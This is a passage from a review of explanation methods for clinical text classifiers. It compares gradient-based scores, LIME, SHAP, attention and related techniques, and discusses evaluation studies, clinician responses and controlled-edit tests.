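For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine datasets and 0.87 on the worst. Gradient times input had a precision of 0.29 to 0.59. Integrated gradients had exactly the same precision with a zero baseline, and 0.47 to 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline. For the LSTMs, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts, while the gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts.

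The method that worked best on BERT took the norm of the gradient. A norm has no sign, so the scores were good at identifying relevant tokens but could not show whether a token raised or lowered the classifier's output. Averaging the same gradient over the embedding dimensions, instead of taking its norm, lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. A clinical paper that reports only "gradient-based scores" does not specify which was used, though the choice can decide the result.

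The texts were film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and a planted token is a much clearer signal than anything in a discharge summary. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier tests but warn that a model may behave quite differently on texts without the shortcut. Good precision here shows that a method can find one or two decisive tokens, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle a mortality prediction that rests on dozens of weak signs.

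### Infidelity, stability and a mortality model

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order, as Leemann and colleagues' removal test also did. For a change I to the input and a list of scores φ, it compares the predicted change in output with the actual one:

infidelity = average over I of ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

The toy classifier for "no pneumonia" shows that the choice of changes can reverse which method has the lower infidelity. If the test deletes one word at a time, the occlusion scores of −1 and −4 predict both results exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values of +1 and −2 are off by 2 each time, so their infidelity is 4. When both words are deleted, the difference in output is −1, as the Shapley values predict, while the occlusion scores predict −5. Averaged over all three deletions, infidelity is 5.3 for occlusion and 2.7 for Shapley values.

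Stability concerns small changes. If two notes are nearly the same, their scores should be too. A common measure, the local Lipschitz value, is the largest ratio

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over texts x′ close to x. Lower values mean greater stability. A method that gave every note the same scores would get a perfect 0, so the measure is useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) applied both measures to models that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. To measure stability, they made 15 altered copies of each of 35 notes, replacing about a tenth of the tokens in each copy with similar ones. To measure infidelity, they added random noise to the numerical inputs for 100 notes. The models included logistic regression, whose true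 explanation they could calculate, and BigBird, a transformer for long texts.

| Model and scores | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz value |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.0019 | 1.08 |
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 0.034 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, plain gradients | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The true contributions do not score best on either measure. In one example note, SHAP's list of top words matched the true list almost exactly, while LIME's shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive") with it. Their infidelity scores hardly differed. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and ask for better ways to apply the measure to text.

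They also conclude that logistic regression has substantially better explanations than BigBird, but a lower AUC (81.1 against 83.6). The gap in explanation scores in the table is weak support for this. One model takes word frequencies as input and the other takes embeddings, so distances and noise do not mean the same thing in the two. It is safer to compare the two methods on BigBird, where integrated gradients did better on both measures.

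### When LIME disagrees with itself

LIME masks words at random, so its scores can change between runs on the same note. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, warns that identical inputs can produce materially different explanations. The problem should get worse as notes get longer. For a 1,000-word note, the regression must estimate 1,000 weights, so 1,000 masked copies provide only one data point per weight.

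In Bastings and colleagues' tests of BERT with a single planted token in Wikipedia comments, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* uses 5,000 to 10,000 copies per text and adds stability and deletion checks. Miok and colleagues list instability among LIME's faults but did not measure how much its scores vary across repeated runs on the same note.

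Miok and colleagues' other results come from the study of 467 real kidney-stone discharge summaries. In the deletion test on 20 of them, removing random words caused a gentler decline than removing LIME's top-ranked words, so LIME had found words that mattered. The effect of removing the top-ranked words levelled off after the first three or four. But LIME's lists of ten words per note often included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and the underscores that replace names and dates. After they filtered out such tokens, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

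They treat the function words as a weakness of the method. Some may be sampling noise, but others may accurately reflect what the model uses. "No" reverses the meaning of what follows, and the number of underscores could reflect how many dates or names a long stay produced. Filtering makes the list look more medical but doesn't show whether the classifier used the remaining words.

### Medical abstracts and care assessments

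*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested three kinds of explainer on 200 abstracts of research papers rather than patient notes. A BioLinkBERT model classified each study as methodologically rigorous or not. The abstracts were spread evenly across the full range of predicted probabilities, so many were hard cases, and the model classified 70.5% of the 200 correctly.

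SHAP and integrated gradients did about equally well, with AOPCs of 0.222 (95% interval 0.200 to 0.244) and 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247) respectively. This version of AOPC deletes tokens with positive and negative scores separately. Integrated gradients was better at finding tokens that supported rigour, and SHAP was better at finding tokens that counted against it. Both highlighted sensible words such as "randomly", "blind" and "pilot".

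Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual tokens. Across all 80,901 tokens, their scores had a correlation of 0.367 and a Kendall's τ of 0.19, which means they put only about 60% of token pairs in the same order. Two rather different rankings can therefore do equally well in a deletion test, so a good AOPC does not show that a ranking is right. The baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Integrated gradients started from a padded, empty text, to which the classifier gave an 11.7% probability of rigour, although 41.5% of the studies were rigorous.

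The third explainer was GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024. It selected which tokens to mask, received the classifier's new outputs and then assigned the scores. Its AOPC was 0.025 or 0.029, depending on the prompt, and its scores had almost no correlation with those of the other methods. It also cost about a dollar per abstract. The paper attributes the failure to an inherent limitation of language models, but it tested only one older model with two prompts, so the result may not hold for current models.

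Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, used texts closer to clinical notes, from 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits in Germany. The applications contain assessors' descriptions of what each person can still do. A German clinical BERT model predicted the level of care need. Removing the tokens that LRP scored highest lowered the model's F1 by far the most, and removing those that integrated gradients scored highest was a distant second.

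The order changed when one of the researchers checked lists of top phrases, combined over many applications, to see whether each phrase belonged to its assigned area of life, such as mobility or self-care. The researcher judged 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients correct and 86% of those from LRP. This does not contradict the first result, because a single rater was judging plausibility and combining the scores changes them. But a team choosing a method by how sensible its phrases look would have missed LRP's large lead in the removal test.

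### Which method comes out best?

| Classifier and texts | Test | Best | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with an LSTM, film reviews | Comprehensiveness | LIME | Attention |
| BERT, texts with planted tokens | Precision | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
| LSTM, MIMIC-III diabetes | Retraining | Attention | Integrated gradients |
| RoBERTa, MIMIC-III diabetes | Retraining | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients |
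| BioLinkBERT, medical abstracts | AOPC | Integrated gradients and SHAP | GPT-4o |
| German BERT, care assessments | Token removal | LRP | Integrated gradients |

No method does best in every study in the table, and integrated gradients does well in some and poorly in others. Edin and colleagues found that AttInGrad did better than attention when they masked tokens in ICD coding, but none of the studies in the table included it. Results vary partly because of settings such as the baseline, and partly because of the tests themselves. For example, deletion tests favor methods like LIME, which compute their scores by deleting tokens.

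The studies agree more about the highest-scoring words. Established methods usually find influential words better than chance, although some did not clearly do so for anaemia. The few highest-scoring words also account for most of the measurable effect. Madsen and colleagues saw the largest drops after masking 10 or 20% of the tokens and describe the scores of lower-ranked tokens as noisy, which fits the levelling-off in the kidney-stone summaries.

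Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method can be recommended in general and that developers have to test several on their own model and task. For a clinical classifier, comparing methods on one trained model avoids the problem of AOPC limits that differ between models, and the comparison needs random scores as a baseline. Şerbetci and colleagues found that the sizes of the scores in their own data were too arbitrary to compare across methods.

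## Do highlighted words show clinical reasoning?

A mortality model highlights "intubated" and "unresponsive", words that a doctor would also have underlined. We can conclude that the model reasons as the doctor does only if the words make medical sense, the classifier used them, and it used them for a reason that a clinician would accept. That reason must also hold for the next patient, who may be in a different hospital. Studies that ask clinicians about highlights mostly test whether the words make medical sense, which is the easiest of these conditions to meet.

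### Where highlights have proved useful

The best evidence that highlighted words show clinical reasoning comes from models' mistakes. In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* (2024), Talebi, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers to read a doctor's order for a head scan and choose one of ten MRI protocols, the sets of images suited to different clinical questions. They used about 88,000 orders from Stanford and scored the words with integrated gradients. Deleting the highest-scoring words lowered the BERT model's F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones lowered it only to 0.86. The highest-scoring words therefore affected the model's predictions.

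Talebi and colleagues then compared the words with the highest average scores for a protocol with one radiologist's ratings. For seizures, "seizure" and "epilepsy" were rated important by both methods, but the model gave little weight to "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe". For strokes, "CVA", an abbreviation for stroke, was not among the model's highlighted words. For brain tumours, the model gave weight to "rule" and "date", which the radiologist did not consider important. They attribute the weight on these two words to bias, although "rule" may come from "rule out metastases", a phrase doctors use to state their question.

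They also read the highlights on orders the model had got wrong and found problems a developer could act on. In 15% of the errors, the model had not accounted for the patient's age, which can affect the best choice of protocol. Another 28% were flagrant errors, where the prediction was simply wrong or the ranking of the words made no sense for that prediction.

A sensible highlight is weaker evidence of clinical reasoning than a strange one is of a fault. If the model really depends on "date" to choose a tumour protocol, something has probably gone wrong. But a model would depend on "metastases" whether it understood the order or only counted words.

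Highlights can also help medical coders, who have to justify each code from the record. *The Anatomy of Evidence* assumes that directing the coder to the right few lines is often enough. A coder who finds "history of hypertension" there can check the code without knowing whether the classifier used the phrase. For this purpose, the highlighted text only has to support the code, so comparing highlights with evidence marked by people is a fair test.

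### How often highlights match the coders' evidence

The human evidence comes from MDACE, for which two teams of professional coders coded records from 302 MIMIC-III admissions. The first team marked enough text to justify each code, while the second marked all the evidence it found. In the notes that both teams coded, they agreed on 331 codes, but the second team's evidence included all of the first team's for only 55 of them. Even professionals who agreed on a code often marked different words, so an exact match with one team's evidence is a demanding and somewhat arbitrary target.

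*The Anatomy of Evidence* compared the first team's evidence with AttInGrad highlights from the coding models of Edin and colleagues. It used the same 61 notes as Edin and colleagues' test, with 586 evidence spans. In roughly 80% of cases, the best model highlighted at least one token the coders had marked. Exact matches were much rarer and usually involved well-defined disease names such as "anemia" and "hypertension". The models often highlighted more than the coders had, for example by marking "hypertension" in four places. They failed on "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokeniser had split into nine pieces.

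The 80% figure understates the agreement in one respect. Two of the researchers read the cases with no shared token and judged that about half of the highlights still meant the same as the marked evidence. This is a rough estimate, because they had only basic medical knowledge and compared the words without their context.

In other respects the figure is generous, since a single shared token is enough to count. The researchers had also trained the model on marked evidence and picked it from ten trained copies because its explanations scored well. A hospital that chose the most accurate copy might get worse highlights.

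The figure also includes codes that the model did not predict, since it predicted the right code in only 374 of the 586 cases. In the other 212, the model could highlight "hypertension" as the coders had and still fail to predict the code for hypertension. Overlap with human evidence therefore does not guarantee a correct prediction, let alone sound reasoning.

The comparison leaves out codes that the model assigned wrongly, because nobody had marked evidence for a diagnosis that the patient did not have. Coders most need a warning in these cases. A classifier might highlight "pneumonia" in "No evidence of pneumonia" and wrongly assign the code, and the overlap figure would not change.

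### What physicians and coders thought of the passages

Researchers can also ask experts to rate the highlighted text. For each of 100 predicted codes, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician passages chosen by four methods, without saying which method had chosen which passage. Each passage consisted of the four words that a method ranked highest and five words on either side. The physician selected the passages that adequately explained the code.

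| How the passage was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Weights of a word-counting classifier | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row searches the note for the words that best match the code's title, without using a classifier. The physician liked its passages about as much as those from attention. The method had a small advantage because the researchers excluded the roughly 12% of note–code pairs in which no words matched the title. Even so, the physician's approval cannot be evidence that the classifier used a passage, because the physician gave similar approval to passages found by text search.

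*Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test with a transformer. It compares passages chosen by the transformer's attention weights with passages chosen by distillation, which trains a simple word-counting formula for each code to imitate the transformer. Two people without coding experience and six professional coders rated 3,813 passages from each method.

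| How the passage was chosen | Rated informative by lay people | Rated informative by professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 79.75% | 62.34% |
| Distillation | 57.25% | 9.36% |

The lay raters accepted six times as many of the distillation passages as the professionals did. Both groups preferred the attention passages, but only 39% of those that at least one group called highly informative received that rating from both. An explanation that is plausible to a developer or a patient can therefore be useless to a coder.

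The raters judged the highlighted words together with the text around them. In a published example for the code "Dental caries, unspecified", attention ranked the phrase "and right heart catheterization" highest. The passage includes the related words "multiple dental extractions" only because Kim and colleagues added five words on each side. Similarly, the top phrase from distillation concerns abdominal surgery, and "dental extractions" is beside it. A good rating for such a passage shows that the highlight was near useful text, not that the model scored the right words. A nearby highlight still helps a coder, and it fits the finding that transformers mix information mostly between neighbouring words.

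Kim and colleagues conclude that their system can help professional coders but cannot replace their expertise. They did not measure whether the passages made coders faster or more accurate.

### Why a good predictor may be a bad reason

A highlighted word may be a poor reason for the label even when deletion tests have shown that the classifier used it. The models in *The Anatomy of Evidence* highlighted "ACE" (from ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs) along with "hypertension", and the antiviral drug "acyclovir" along with "shingles". For the depressive disorder code, they highlighted "anxiety" along with "depression".

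A hypothetical example shows why a classifier would learn to use a drug name. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have shingles, and 80 of these receive acyclovir. Another 20 patients receive it for other infections. The probability of shingles is 10% before the medication list is read, and 80% for a patient on acyclovir. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 1, a factor of 36, so an additive classifier would be right to add ln 36, or about 3.6, to the logit when the word appears.

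But these patients take acyclovir because a doctor had already diagnosed shingles, probably from a painful rash. *The Anatomy of Evidence* points out that a drug given after a diagnosis does not explain it. A drug the patient took before coming to hospital can indicate a disease, but it should not be the main evidence for the code, since one drug can treat several conditions.

The difference matters when practice changes. If the hospital starts giving acyclovir preventively to 300 of the patients without shingles, only 80 of the 380 patients on the drug have the disease, or 21%. The drug name is then a much weaker reason to predict shingles, while the rash is as good a reason as before. A classifier trained on the old records would still add 3.6 to the logit for the drug name, and its highlights would look just as sensible as they did before the change.

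A highlighted drug name can be consistent with good clinical reasoning, since a doctor who takes over an unfamiliar patient also infers past diagnoses from the medication list. But the doctor knows that ACE inhibitors treat both heart failure and high blood pressure, and would look for further evidence before choosing between them. A highlight on "ACE" does not show whether the classifier does anything comparable. The purpose of the prediction also matters, because a drug name may be acceptable evidence for predicting who will need a longer stay but not for justifying a diagnosis on a bill.

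### How thousands of scores become a list of words

In clinical papers, researchers often combine the scores from many notes into one list of important words and present it as evidence that the model learned something medically sound. How they filter and average the scores can determine what the list is able to show.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, predicted in-hospital death from admission notes and a table of measurements such as heart rate and urine output. They computed integrated gradients, then dropped numbers and tokens of one or two characters to make the results easier to read. They also set aside common words such as "in", "to" and "with", and a clinical expert interpreted the rest. "Failure" and "pain" ranked highest, and the top 20 included "pneumonia", "fall", "status" and "shock".

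The filter removes "no", the most common sign that a finding is absent, so a reader of the finished list cannot tell whether "pneumonia" scored highly in notes that record the disease as present or as absent. The filter also removes "MI" (myocardial infarction), "PE" (pulmonary embolism), and every age and blood pressure in the notes. "In" and "to" are also two characters long, so either the filter was not strict or the common words were set aside before it was applied.

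Gao and colleagues acknowledge that negation can change the meaning of words such as "fall", and plan to use software that detects it. They claim only face validity for the list, meaning that some of its words look clinically relevant. That claim is fair, but their data show that face validity is weak evidence of clinical reasoning. All the patients had heart failure, so the word "failure" probably appears in most of the notes and cannot by itself distinguish patients who died from those who survived. It may have scored highly because of phrases such as "respiratory failure", or because integrated gradients compares each note with a baseline rather than with other patients' notes.

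The list also explains the part of the model that uses the notes, which is the weaker part. The notes alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.701, compared with 0.790 for the measurements alone and 0.838 for both together. Because BERT cannot process a long note at once, Gao and colleagues split each note into chunks and used only the highest risk predicted from any chunk. A word in another chunk could have a high score within that chunk without affecting the patient's final prediction.

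In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CT reports and other records of 967 patients to predict whether a kidney tumour was malignant. For each report in the test set, they computed integrated gradients for the words and summed the absolute values over the embedding dimensions. They then averaged the scores of each word's pieces, dropped words of one or two characters and kept the 15 highest-scoring words. Finally, they divided each word's total score by the number of times it appeared in the top 15.

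| Step | Study | What the list no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Taking absolute values | Fan and colleagues | Whether a word raised or lowered the prediction |
| Dropping words of one or two characters | Both | "No", short abbreviations, "cm" and single digits |
| Dropping all numbers | Gao and colleagues | Ages and measurements |
| Keeping 15 words per note | Fan and colleagues | Notes in which the word scored low |
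| Dividing by the number of occurrences | Fan and colleagues | How many notes the average is based on |

"Greater", "irregularly" and "huge" had the highest relevance scores. Fan and colleagues interpret these scores as a strong association with malignancy, but absolute values cannot show this, because a word that strongly lowers the predicted risk also gets a high score. In one of their benign examples, the highlighted words include "unchanged" and "simple", from a description of simple cysts. Such words could rank beside "huge", and a reader who took every high score as a sign of cancer would get their meaning backwards. "Huge" may well have raised the predicted risk, but the researchers would have needed signed scores to show it.

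The averaging favours rare words. If "huge" makes the top 15 in two reports, scoring 0.9 each time, and "mass" does so in 100 reports, with an average score of 0.4, "huge" ranks far above "mass", although its scores total only 1.8 and those for "mass" total 40. The test set had about 190 patients, and the paper doesn't mention a minimum number of reports in which a word had to appear. Talebi and colleagues, by contrast, left out words that appeared in fewer than three texts.

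The filter can also remove the lesion measurements a urologist would want, while keeping words such as "huge". Lesion size was the most important imaging feature when Fan and colleagues analysed the structured features separately. In the text, however, a tokeniser that splits at punctuation turns "2.3 cm" into "2", ".", "3" and "cm", and the filter removes all four.

Fan and colleagues support their reading with medical literature that links irregular tumour margins to more aggressive cancer. This makes "irregularly" a plausible sign of malignancy, but its score could also reflect how the data were labelled. The labels came from diagnosis codes, which may depend on a radiologist's interpretation of the scan when the patient had no operation. A radiologist who suspects cancer may choose the word "irregularly", and the same suspicion may lead to the code. The model would then be predicting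 the radiologist's opinion from the radiologist's wording, a circularity that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The codes agreed with the pathology in all 89 patients who had relevant pathology reports. This is reassuring for those patients, but it doesn't test the codes of patients who never had surgery.

A list like this is still useful for choosing what to investigate. Fan and colleagues were concerned that words about treatment could reveal the outcome, so they searched the reports for "surgically". They found it in 17 of 1,338 reports, and none of those patients had a recorded kidney procedure before the date of diagnosis. This makes leakage from completed operations unlikely. Attribution scores could not have provided this evidence, which came from counting reports and checking dates.

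### What readers make of explanations

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 78% were nurses and 9% physicians. The clinicians saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes: LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar patients, and reasons written by GPT-4. Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Highlights on words such as "of" and "with" particularly bothered some of them.

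Fourteen participants said that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking. One approved of the highlights on "intubated" and "unresponsive", and another liked the strong colour on the patient's age. These comments show that clinicians found the highlighted words plausible. But plausibility also made GPT-4's written reasons the favourite explanation, even though they were not based on the classifier's calculations. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, and gave its three best reasons for the outcome and three against.

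Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to make sure none contained obviously wrong or irrelevant information. This was reasonable for a survey of preferences, but in daily use nobody would remove the bad explanations first.

Participants could not have learned from any of the explanations how accurate the model was, even if a highlighted word such as "intubated" impressed them. Hou and Wang's model had a micro-F1 of 87.86, which for a single yes-or-no label is the same as the percentage of correct predictions. A program that always predicted survival would be right more often, 89.6% of the time, because 8,797 of the 9,822 patients in the test data survived. The model did identify some of the deaths, though, and its macro-F1 of 66.43 is well above the 47 that such a program would get.

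The format of an explanation can affect how people rate it more than its content does. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations based on occlusion and on SHAP with members of the public and medical students. Participants reported understanding and trusting the occlusion explanations more. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for format, and they suggest that participants had preferred text. If a hospital asked its staff to choose between attribution methods, their choice could therefore depend on how the explanations were presented rather than on the methods themselves.

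Adding more explanation also makes people like a system more. A 2025 trial compared a prediction alone, a prediction with SHAP scores, and a prediction with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. Average agreement with "I think I would like to use this system frequently" was 2.97, 3.63 and 4.08 respectively on a five-point scale. Ratings of ease of use rose from 3.60 to 3.94 and 4.17, while ratings of unnecessary complexity hardly changed. The interpretation evidently made the scores easier to accept, but the ratings don't measure whether users were right to accept them, because users might have liked a fluent interpretation of a wrong prediction just as much.

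Rosenbacke describes the aim as enough trust for clinicians to use AI comfortably, but not so much that they defer to it against their own judgement. Testing this requires cases where the model is wrong.

An Italian project did include such cases, using structured data on whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* had ten experienced clinicians evaluate SHAP, a decision-tree method and a Bayesian network. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska found that clinicians followed 86% of the advice, although only half of the predictions were correct. If both figures refer to the same cases, the clinicians followed at least 72% of the wrong advice, even if they accepted every correct prediction. The sample is very small, and no comparison group worked without explanations, so we cannot tell how much the explanations contributed.

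A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, made that comparison with images of skin conditions instead of notes. According to Digital Health Insights, primary care physicians and lay people received a prediction alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with images of similar cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The written explanations raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and participants often found vague ones more convincing. People also relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

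These results count against the kind of explanation that Hou and Wang's participants liked best. They apply less directly to highlights, because the reader still goes back to the note. But highlights shown before the clinician has read the note could have a similar effect, by suggesting which findings matter. The skin study's proposed remedy, making users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output, would be easy to try with highlighted notes.

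Convincing explanations may also receive the least scrutiny. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff discussed SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to alter the prediction. One clinician would ask for the counterfactual explanation if the SHAP scores weren't "immediately convincing". Several others regarded SHAP as enough for routine use. This saves time, but a wrong prediction with sensible-looking scores would not prompt anyone to look further.

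There is still little evidence on how explanations affect clinical decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, write that the role of explanations in improving these decisions "remains poorly understood".

### The "false hope" critique and a reply

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that region mattered. People fill this gap by assuming that the model used the feature they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians rely on thorough testing of a model's performance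 rather than on explanations of single predictions.

This objection also applies to text, although a word has a meaning and a patch of an X-ray does not. A highlight on "pneumonia" does not show whether the model used the word as a current diagnosis, a suspicion or part of the family history, or whether it used information from other words that the transformer had stored at that position. A reader who assumes that the model took it as a current diagnosis is making the same mistake as the radiologist with the heat map.

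Cinà, Röber and colleagues replied in *Why We Do Need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) that some of the concerns are valid. But they argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of these systems, and that explanations remain central to how people and machines work together. They are right that validation is incomplete, because a doctor who knows that a model is correct for 93% of patients cannot tell from that figure whether a particular patient is among the other 7%.

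An explanation can fill that gap only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. Talebi and colleagues found some errors with nonsensical highlights, but most of the errors they analysed were of other kinds, such as orders that raised several clinical questions at once (52%). Neither Hou and Wang nor Kim and colleagues tested whether highlights helped anyone notice a wrong prediction, so the benefit described in the reply still has to be demonstrated for clinical notes.

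The two sides disagree less about developers using explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that examining explanations across many cases can help find faults in a model. A developer who misreads one highlight can look at a hundred more, or change the words and run the model again, but a doctor deciding about one patient usually has neither the time nor the access to do this.

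## What gives stronger evidence than a list of token scores?

When a highlight looks suspicious, a developer can change the highlighted words and run the classifier again. Doing this systematically gives more direct evidence than a list of token scores, because it measures the effect of one specific change rather than dividing an output among a thousand tokens. Other researchers compute scores for phrases, medical concepts or features inside the network instead of tokens, and some train the model to make its scores more meaningful.

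### Controlled edits

A controlled edit changes one fact in a note and leaves the rest unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues used such edits to test the effect of age, gender and ethnicity. A developer can also edit clinical facts by negating a finding, swapping a drug or deleting every mention of a disease. A careful edit produces a note that a doctor could have written, so the classifier's response is less likely to come from unnatural text than when a test deletes single tokens. The whole network processes the edited note afresh, so it does not matter at which positions the encoder stores information.

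Coding models highlighted the antiviral drug acyclovir along with "shingles". Suppose a developer suspects that one classifier assigns the shingles code on the strength of the drug name alone. A test could run like this:

1. Write down the hypothesis and what would refute it. Here, the hypothesis is that the predicted probability stays above 50% in most notes after every mention of shingles has gone. If it falls below 50% in most notes, the hypothesis is wrong.
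2. Choose 100 notes that mention both the disease and the drug, none of them from the training data.
3. Make four versions of each note, with or without the disease, and with acyclovir or a drug for an unrelated condition. Deleting the disease includes deleting "zoster", "VZV" and the description of the rash. Swapping the drug includes its brand names and its dose, because "800 mg five times daily" could give acyclovir away.
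4. Add a control edit that should make no difference, such as swapping one statin for another.
5. Ask a clinician who has not seen the model's outputs whether the edited notes make sense and which of them still justify the code.
6. Run every version and compare the outputs within each note. To make a claim about more than this one classifier, repeat the test on copies trained from other seeds.

The averages below are invented.

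| Version of the note | Mean logit | Probability at that logit |
|---|---|---|
| Shingles and acyclovir | 3.0 | 95% |
| Shingles, unrelated drug | 0.5 | 62% |
| No shingles, acyclovir | 2.2 | 90% |
| No shingles, unrelated drug | −2.5 | 8% |
| Shingles and acyclovir, statin swapped | 2.9 | 95% |

When the note contains acyclovir, deleting every reference to the disease lowers the logit by only 0.8 on average. If the individual notes resemble these averages, the hypothesis holds, and the classifier would probably assign the shingles code to a patient who takes acyclovir preventively. The drug name raises the logit by 2.5 when the note mentions the disease and by 4.7 when it does not, but a single token score would have to combine these two effects into one number.

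An edit tests only a hypothesis that someone has already thought of, and relevance maps are useful for finding hypotheses to test. The result is also only as reliable as the edits. If one "zoster" is left in a copied passage, the disease will seem to matter less to the classifier than it does. The test measures an effect on the classifier, so it cannot show what would happen if the patient stopped taking the drug.

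Checking how the output responds to edits is worthwhile before looking at any explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, edited film-review sentences by deleting their one emotional word or by adding an emotional clause. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. In the remaining cases, the edits did not have the effect a reader would expect, so a map showing that the edited words had that effect would have been wrong.

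### Scoring phrases and medical concepts

Methods that remove words can also remove whole findings, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". In the toy classifier, the phrase "no pneumonia" gets a single score of −1, so there is no need to divide the interaction of −4 between its two words. It also no longer matters how rare words are split into pieces. There are fewer interactions to test, because a note has far fewer pairs of findings than pairs of tokens.

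Scoring a medical concept means removing all mentions of it together. This handles repeated mentions, which each score 0 when occlusion removes them one at a time and any one of them is enough for the prediction. Adding up those token scores can't replace this test, because the sum would still be 0.

Scoring concepts instead of words still requires someone to choose what replaces the missing text, and concepts can interact just as words do. The boundaries drawn around a concept can also leave out words that change its meaning. If an extraction program returns only "pneumonia" from "No fever, cough or pneumonia", it loses the "no", so each concept needs a status such as present, absent or family history. A fact that the program fails to extract gets no score, however much the classifier relied on it.

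### Shortening the note before classification

A more drastic approach gives the classifier only keywords. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TT-XAI* to predict long hospital stays from 467 kidney-stone discharge summaries. Their keyword program, RaKUn, links each word to the next one in a graph and ranks words by how many of the shortest paths between other words pass through them. It also merges spelling variants and joins neighbouring words into phrases. RaKUn uses no labels, so its ranking does not take into account how words relate to length of stay.

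With inputs limited to 512 tokens, ModernBERT had an F1 of 0.767 on keywords and 0.665 on the original text. Its accuracy was 74% on keywords and 64% on the original text, compared with 53% for always guessing a long stay. Part of the gain may come from coverage, because the summaries often exceeded 6,000 tokens and the limit cut off most of their text, whereas the keywords came from the whole summary. At 1,024 tokens the F1 scores were closer, at 0.743 on keywords and 0.690 on the original text. ModernBERT can take up to 8,192 tokens.

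Miok and colleagues also changed LIME so that it masked only keywords and drug-related terms. They deleted the top-ranked words one by one in 20 correctly classified long-stay notes and measured the area under the curve of predicted probability, which was 0.668 for the focused version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME (lower is better). The improvement is modest, the sample is small, and they did not compare the results with random deletions. Three specialists gave higher ratings when the method used keywords (3.15 against 2.58 out of 5, on ten cases), but they were rating reasoning written by a language model, not the token scores.

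A classifier trained on keywords cannot use anything outside the list, which makes its behaviour easier to examine, but the list loses context. RaKUn used a minimum token length of three, which would drop "no", and a ranked list does not preserve the note's word order. "No hydronephrosis" (no swelling of a kidney) could then reach the classifier as "hydronephrosis", and no explanation of the classifier could reveal the mistake, because keyword extraction had already removed the negation.

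### Features inside the network

Even a correct token score does not show which of the facts held in the vector at that position mattered. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that re-expresses a vector h as a sum of many fixed directions dⱼ, of which only a few are active at once:

h ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with most zⱼ equal to 0

Each direction is a feature, and zⱼ is its activation. Training keeps the sum close to h while limiting the number of active features. A person or a language model names each feature by looking at the passages where its activation is highest. Ideally, "pneumonia" in "No evidence of pneumonia" would activate one feature for lung infection and another for denied findings. Researchers could then test which of them the classifier used.

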